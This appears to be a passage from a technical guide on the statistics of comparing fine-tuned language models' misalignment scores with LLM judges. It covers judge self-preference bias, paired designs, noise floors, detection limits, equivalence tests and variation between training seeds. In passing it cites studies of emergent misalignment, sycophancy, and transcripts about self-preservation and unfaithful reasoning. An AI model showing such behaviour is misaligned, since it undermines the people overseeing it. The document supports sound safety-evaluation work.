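A judge may also favour text from its own model family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with yes-or-no criteria, which are closer to a trait rubric than pairwise comparisons are. Some criteria were objective enough for a program to check, such as whether a text avoided commas. Even on these criteria, some judges wrongly passed their own failed outputs over 50% more often than those of unrelated models.

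Self-preference varied widely. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, it shifted scores by up to 10 points, but Llama 4 Maverick was less likely to overrate its own answers than other models' answers. These figures are less certain than those for the objective criteria because the reference was a majority vote of judges. Combining judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

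A judge's favouritism towards its own model family is hard to measure because that family's answers may deserve their high scores. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight families judge one another's answers in pairs. When they compared how each judge treated its own family and the others, Qwen appeared strongly biased, at 16.0 points, and Yi unbiased, at −0.4. But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers instead compared different judges on the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both showed a same-family advantage of 7.6 points. Across the four families, this advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

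Predictability may explain much of this family effect. On average, judges gave each token (a word or part of one) about twice the probability when the text came from their own model family. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues don't claim to have shown that predictability causes it.

Two models fine-tuned from the same base start out equally related to the judge, so much of its favouritism should cancel when they are compared. It may not cancel if only one of them was trained on text written by a model from the judge's family. The direction of the bias is also harder to predict for traits, since a judge that favours familiar text might give it a lower score for malice and a higher one for honesty. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those related to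 the judge, and recommends measuring errors separately for each combination of model and judge.

A cheaper first check, based on Awuni and colleagues' method, is to score the same responses with a related judge and an unrelated one, then compare the gaps between the two models' scores. Suppose the related judge gives the models malice scores of 20 and 30, and the unrelated judge gives them 28 and 32. The gaps are 10 and 4, so 6 points depend on the choice of judge. Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes each judge's general leniency, but the 6-point difference could still come from kinship, style or a difference in how the judges space their scores. Human labels on both models' responses would show which gap is closer to the truth.

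## How large a difference the judge must resolve

Even if a judge errs equally on both models, the models' average scores vary by chance. If two models average 34 and 31 for malice, the team needs to know how likely its measurement was to detect a true gap of three points. The *smallest resolvable difference* is the smallest true gap that the measurement would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. It depends on the questions, responses and training runs as well as the judge, so a comparison can be imprecise even when the judge is precise.

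### Where the chance variation comes from

| Source | Why the result could have been different | What reduces the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Other questions might have provoked more or less malice | More questions, or the same questions for both models |
| Sampled responses | A model answers the same question differently each time | More responses |
| Judge calls | A judge may score the same response differently each time | Scoring each response several times |
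| Calibration labels | Another human-labelled sample would have given a different correction | More human labels |
| Training runs | The same training with another random seed gives a different model | More training runs |

Ten thousand responses to one question give a precise average for that question but don't show how the model answers others. Differential error stays the same however many responses the judge scores.

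Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for the first two sources. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool, and each score as the model's true average on that question plus a random error. If a model answers *n* questions *K* times each, the variance of its overall average is

(question variance + response variance / *K*) / *n*

Miller warns against treating all *nK* responses as independent, because answers to the same question tend to get similar scores. The same problem arises when questions come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

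The choice of questions probably matters a lot for fine-tuned models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes the misalignment that follows narrow fine-tuning as broad but uneven across questions. The original models' internal activations on a question could also predict how aligned the answers would be after fine-tuning, so some questions seem predictably more likely to draw misaligned answers.

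### Solving the opening example

Suppose that both models answer the same 20 questions ten times each, that each model's scores have a standard deviation of 30, and that two scores for the same question have a correlation of 0.3. The total variance is 30², or 900. Differences between questions account for 30% of it, or 270, and differences between answers to the same question account for the other 630.

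A standard deviation of 30 is realistic, because the standard errors Grant and colleagues report imply about 28 for steering and 37 for inoculation prompting. The correlation of 0.3 is only an assumption, and a team should replace it with an estimate from its own scores.

The simplest analysis compares the two averages and ignores the fact that the models answered the same questions. Because of the correlation, 200 responses are worth only

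200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 54

independent ones. Each average therefore has a standard error of 30/√54, or 4.1 points, and the gap between them has a standard error of 5.8. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true gap has to be 2.80 standard errors, which is about 16 points.

A paired analysis subtracts one model's average from the other's on each question and then averages the 20 differences. If a question raises both models' scores by the same amount, its effect cancels. Miller's formula for the smallest resolvable difference is

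δ = 2.80 × √[(ω² + σ₁²/*K* + σ₂²/*K*) / *n*]

where ω² is the variance of the true gap from question to question, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the two models' response variances. If the true gap is the same on every question, ω² is zero and

δ = 2.80 × √[(63 + 63) / 20] ≈ 7 points.

With only 20 questions, a *t*-test is more accurate than this approximation and gives 7.4.

A true gap of 3 points is less than half the smallest difference this measurement can reliably resolve, which is about 7 points. It would be significant only about 22% of the time. An observed gap must be at least 4.9 points to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would overstate the true gap by at least 1.9 points. But the same measurement would easily separate a base model at 5 from an evil persona at 90, because their 85-point gap is about 12 times the smallest resolvable difference.

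Grant and colleagues' paired tests suggest that 7 points is about right. Across 20 questions, a 4.2-point gap between two versions of inoculation prompting had a *p*-value of 0.041, and a 3.9-point drop after further training without a defence had a *p*-value of 0.15. These values imply smallest resolvable differences of about 6 and 8 points. The 4.2-point gap was significant despite being smaller than 6 points because a gap of that size still has a reasonable chance of reaching significance, though below 80%.

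The figure of 7 assumes that no question affects one model more than the other, which is rarely quite true. If the question effects in the two models had a correlation of 0.8 instead of 1, the smallest resolvable difference would be 9.6 points. That is still much smaller than 16 points, so a team should always give both models the same questions and analyse the scores in pairs.

### More questions or more responses

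The table gives the smallest resolvable difference in points for several ways of dividing the responses. The last column uses the correlation of 0.8.

| Questions × responses to each | Responses per model | Unpaired | Paired, same gap on every question | Paired, gap varies by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 10 | 200 | 16.2 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| 200 × 1 | 200 | 8.4 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 20 × 50 | 1,000 | 14.9 | 3.1 | 7.2 |
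| 100 × 10 | 1,000 | 7.2 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

For the same number of responses, using more questions is never worse and usually better. With 20 questions, the unpaired analysis can't resolve a difference smaller than 14.6 points, even with unlimited responses. Asking 200 questions once each takes no more model time than asking 20 questions ten times each, and it lowers the smallest resolvable difference to 8.4 points. It still makes sense to collect at least two responses per question, because a team needs repeated answers to estimate how much of the variance comes from sampling.

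To resolve the 3-point gap with ten responses per question, the team would need about 110 questions if the gap were the same on every question, and about 200 if it varied as in the last column. The questions have to differ in substance. If a team makes 100 questions by rewording 20, the answers within each group of rewordings will be similar, and the gain will be much smaller than the table shows. Miller's clustered standard errors account for such groups.

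Later work confirms that pairing and repeated answers can make much smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models with about half of their answers correct must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. With pairing and averaging over many answers per problem, 2 to 4 points are enough. For an 80% chance of reaching significance, the true gap must be about 1.4 times these thresholds.

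Wang also found that in paired comparisons, sampled answers usually caused more variation than the choice of questions, which is when extra responses to each question help most. But all of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and Wang leaves open whether this holds for other kinds of test. Two fine-tuned models could differ sharply on a few provocative questions and hardly at all on the rest, in which case adding questions would help more than adding responses.

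Miller advises against reducing the variation by lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable words more often. Miller's reasons are that this changes the behaviour under test and can turn variation between answers into variation between questions. In one of Miller's true-or-false examples, setting the temperature to zero tripled the question variance. In a malice test, lowering the temperature could also hide a harmful answer that the model would otherwise give one time in ten.

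### What the judge and the human labels add

To test Bloom, Gupta and colleagues had judges rescore the same transcripts, changing part of the prompt on every call so that the system couldn't reuse cached work. The Claude judges stayed consistent, but GPT-5's scores varied, especially on transcripts about self-preservation and unfaithful reasoning, and they varied more when it judged without extended reasoning.

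GPT-5's scores also varied more on transcripts with higher average scores. With a judge like that, a model with more of the trait would have a noisier average, so a team shouldn't estimate the judge's noise from harmless responses alone.

A consistent judge adds very little noise to an average over 200 responses. Grant and colleagues happened to repeat six training runs that produced exactly the same responses. When the judge scored these responses again, the averages changed by at most 0.4 points, while the standard error of the steering-defended model's average was 2.0.

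In the worked example, the response variance of 630 already includes any inconsistency in the judge. If the judge's scores for a single response had a standard deviation of 5 points, that inconsistency would account for 25 of the 630. Scoring every response many times would then lower the smallest resolvable difference only from 7.0 to 6.9 points. If the standard deviation were 15, repeated scoring would lower it to 5.6. A team should therefore test the judge's repeatability on a few dozen responses, and score the rest repeatedly only if the judge proves erratic.

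The number of human labels can limit how small a difference the judge can resolve. As Lee and colleagues note, error-bar methods such as Miller's treat the judge's labels as correct. If the team instead uses human labels to correct each model's average, the correction has its own standard error. If people label 100 responses from each model, and the differences between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 12, the correction raises the smallest resolvable difference from 7.0 to 8.5 points. With that many human labels, even unlimited judge scores would not bring it below 4.8 points. Resolving a difference of 3 points would take at least 250 human labels per model.

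A team can avoid this cost by leaving the averages uncorrected, but only if the judge's average error is the same on both models.

### Scoring one model against itself

The calculation so far depends on assumptions about variances and independence, which a same-model test checks directly. The tester generates two independent batches of responses from one model, runs them through the whole procedure as if they came from two models, and records the gap. Since the true gap is zero, repeating this many times shows how large a gap chance alone produces. The spread of these gaps is the *noise floor*.

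In the worked example, the gap between two batches of answers to the same 20 questions should have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so 95% of gaps should be smaller than 4.9 points. If the tester finds a standard deviation of 4, something is adding variation that the formula doesn't include. For example, the provider may have changed the judge between batches, or the software may have reused some responses. A standard deviation far below 2.5 could mean that the second batch is partly a copy of the first.

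The tester can also run the planned significance test on each pair of batches. Out of 100 pairs, about 5 should come out significant, and anything from 1 to 10 is compatible with a sound test. The batches should be as separate as those in the real comparison. If the team will score its two models on different days, splitting a single day's responses would miss any change in the judge between days.

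The noise floor also depends on which model is used to measure it. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that scores varied most in scenarios with mid-range averages, and very little where the behaviour almost always or almost never appeared. A harmless base model will therefore give a noise floor that is too low for comparing two models that score around 33. A partly affected model, such as one of the two in the comparison, is a better choice.

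A noise floor measured on one model is only a minimum estimate of the noise in a comparison, because it doesn't include how much more some questions provoke one model than another, or how much a model would change if the team trained it again. A gap well inside the noise floor is therefore no evidence of a difference, but a gap outside it may still come from the choice of questions or an unusual training run.

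### Limits of blank and of detection

Some teams only want to know whether a fine-tuned model shows any more of the trait than its base model. Chemists face a similar problem when they test for traces of a substance, because an instrument may give a small reading even for a sample that contains none. Clinical laboratories use two limits to deal with this.

- The *limit of blank* is the highest reading that a sample without the substance is likely to give. It equals the average blank reading plus 1.645 times the standard deviation of the blank readings, which about 5% of blanks exceed.
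- The *limit of detection* is the lowest level that the test will reliably tell apart from a blank. It equals the limit of blank plus 1.645 times the standard deviation of the readings from a sample with a low level of the substance. A sample at this level reads above the limit of blank about 95% of the time.

For a trait judge, a blank reading is the average score of a whole batch from the base model. The low-level sample is a graded control at the bottom of the ladder, such as a weakly steered model whose responses readers find mildly malicious. Suppose that the base model's batches average 5 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the mild control's batches average 8 with a standard deviation of 1.2. Then

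limit of blank = 5 + 1.645 × 0.6 ≈ 6.0

limit of detection = 6.0 + 1.645 × 1.2 ≈ 8.0.

If a fine-tuned model averages 7, its average is above the limit of blank, so the team can report that it scores higher than the base model. If it averages 5.5, the team has detected no increase but can't rule one out, because a true average of 7 would sometimes give such a result. The team can add that the test would probably have detected a true average of 8 or more.

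The low-level control is essential because an overly strict judge can produce a limit of blank of zero. Grant and colleagues' base model averaged 0.0 for evil with a standard error of 0.0, which would put the limit at zero. If the mildly malicious control also scores 0, the judge can't detect malice at that level, regardless of the calculated limit.

If the blank averages don't follow a normal distribution, the tester can use the value that only 5% of them exceed. A model fine-tuned on trait-free data, if the team has one, is a better blank than the base model.

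These limits can be used to judge whether a model shows the trait at all, but not whether models scoring 34 and 31 differ, because scores vary more in the middle of the scale.

### Fixing the difference that matters

No calculation can settle whether a 3-point difference in malice matters, so the team has to decide this itself before it sees the scores. Afterwards, it will be tempted to call the difference important only if it favours the new method.

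The margin is easier to interpret as a share of the span between the two controls. With a base model at 5 and an evil persona at 90, the span is 85 points. If one reply in a hundred changed from a typical base-model answer to a typical evil one, the average would rise by 0.85 points, or 1% of the span. A gap of 3 points is therefore equivalent to about 3.5 more flagrantly malicious replies per hundred, and the smallest resolvable difference of 7 points to about 8. A gap may matter to a developer even when it is too small for the measurement to resolve.

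Shares also make it easier to compare judges. If another judge scores the same controls 10 and 50, its span is only 40 points, and a 3-point gap is 7.5% of it. But a share depends on how extreme the persona is. And if the judge's scale is uneven, 5% of the span may represent more malice in one part of the scale than in another. The team should therefore keep the controls fixed and report the gap in points as well. A 3-point gap could also come from many slightly harsher replies and no flagrant ones, so someone should look at the individual scores.

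The team should also settle the other choices in advance, including any cut-off for counting a response as malicious. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), moving the cut-off from 50 to 90 changed the misalignment rates but not the overall pattern before and after fine-tuning. The ranking of two similar models may depend more on the cut-off.

If a team tests ten independent traits at the 5% level and the models don't differ on any of them, the team has a 40% chance of getting at least one significant result. Dividing the significance level by ten brings that chance down to just under 5%, but it raises the smallest resolvable difference in the worked example from 7.0 to 9.2 points.

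### Reading the result

Suppose the team has set a margin of 5 points, about 6% of the span. The table shows five possible results. The first four use the worked example's standard error of 2.5, and the last comes from a much larger test.

| Observed gap | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.5 | 7.1 to 16.9 | 7.9 to 16.1 | The models differ by enough to matter |
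| 6 | 2.5 | 1.1 to 10.9 | 1.9 to 10.1 | The models differ, but perhaps not by enough to matter |
| 3 | 2.5 | −1.9 to 7.9 | −1.1 to 7.1 | Unresolved |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −4.4 to 5.4 | −3.6 to 4.6 | Any difference is too small to matter |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.7 to 3.3 | The models differ, but not by enough to matter |

The gaps of 3 and 0.5 are both non-significant, but they support different conclusions. A non-significant result only means that the data are compatible with no difference. To claim that any difference is too small to matter, the team needs an *equivalence test*. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction, to reject a gap of 5 points or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and 5, as it does for the gap of 0.5.

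Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. Even if the two models were exactly equal, the measurement in the worked example would have about a 27% chance of establishing equivalence within 5 points. With a margin of 3 points it would have no chance, because the 90% interval extends more than 4 points on either side of the observed gap. To have an 80% chance with ten responses per question, the team would need about 44 questions for a margin of 5 points and 120 for a margin of 3, even if the true gap were zero on every question.

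By this standard, the evidence that Grant and colleagues' two defences are comparable is fairly weak. The defences differed by 1.7 points, with a 90% interval of about −3.7 to 7.1 based on the published standard errors. This would establish equivalence within 8 points but not within 5. A paired analysis might narrow the interval.

If a team only needs to show that a new method is no worse than an old one, a single one-sided test is enough. The new method passes if the upper end of the 90% interval for its extra malice is below the margin. The lower end doesn't matter, because a less malicious model is acceptable.

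### Two checkpoints and two training methods

So far the comparison has been between two checkpoints (saved models), which is the right comparison for a company deciding which of them to release. But a claim that one training method is safer than another is about all the models each method would produce, and a team with one checkpoint per method has a sample of only one from each.

Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, and a different random seed can produce a model with more or less of the trait. If repeated runs of one method have true malice averages with a standard deviation of 3 points, then with one run per method the smallest resolvable difference rises from 7 to about 14 points. Unlimited responses would lower it only to 12. The team wouldn't know this from its own data, because a single run doesn't show how much runs vary.

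Wang shows that standard significance tests can mistake seed variation for a real difference. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, so about 5% of the pairs should have differed significantly at the 5% level. The share was higher on NQ, a question-answering benchmark, and lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The excess on NQ is possible because a seed can shift a model's answers to many questions at once, while the tests treat each question as independent evidence.

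These benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show how much trait scores vary between seeds. A related result suggests that trait scores can vary considerably within one method. Grant and colleagues trained models on sycophantic data with inoculation prompting, using one of nine prompts each time, and the final sycophancy scores ranged from 2.3 to 14.1 (standard deviation 4.2). Some of that variation may be due to chance in training, but a team that tries only one prompt can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the prompt's wording. Testing a claim about inoculation prompting in general therefore requires several prompts as well as several seeds.

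Repeating a run with the same seed doesn't help. Grant and colleagues' six repeated runs gave identical responses because they used the same seed. Several checkpoints from one run also share a seed, so they can't replace runs with different seeds. They are still useful because the trait can appear suddenly. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models and found that broad misalignment emerged late, after the models had nearly finished learning the intended task. If one method reaches this stage sooner, comparing the two methods at a single training step could make it look much worse, even if both end up in the same place.

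Some recent studies repeat their training. Schreiber and Goldstein used several seeds, and *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* reports the mean of three runs. Three runs are much better than one but give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs, because the 95% interval for the standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to six times it. With a true standard deviation of 3 points and 200 responses per run, three runs per method could resolve a gap of about 11 points. Resolving a gap of 3 points would take about 23 runs per method.

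If the number of responses is limited, a team should spread them over several runs. With 1,000 responses per method, a single run could resolve a difference of about 12 points at best, while five runs of 200 responses each could resolve about 7. The extra training takes little time for small models. One of Grant and colleagues' runs took about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, so five runs of each defence would take two and a half hours.
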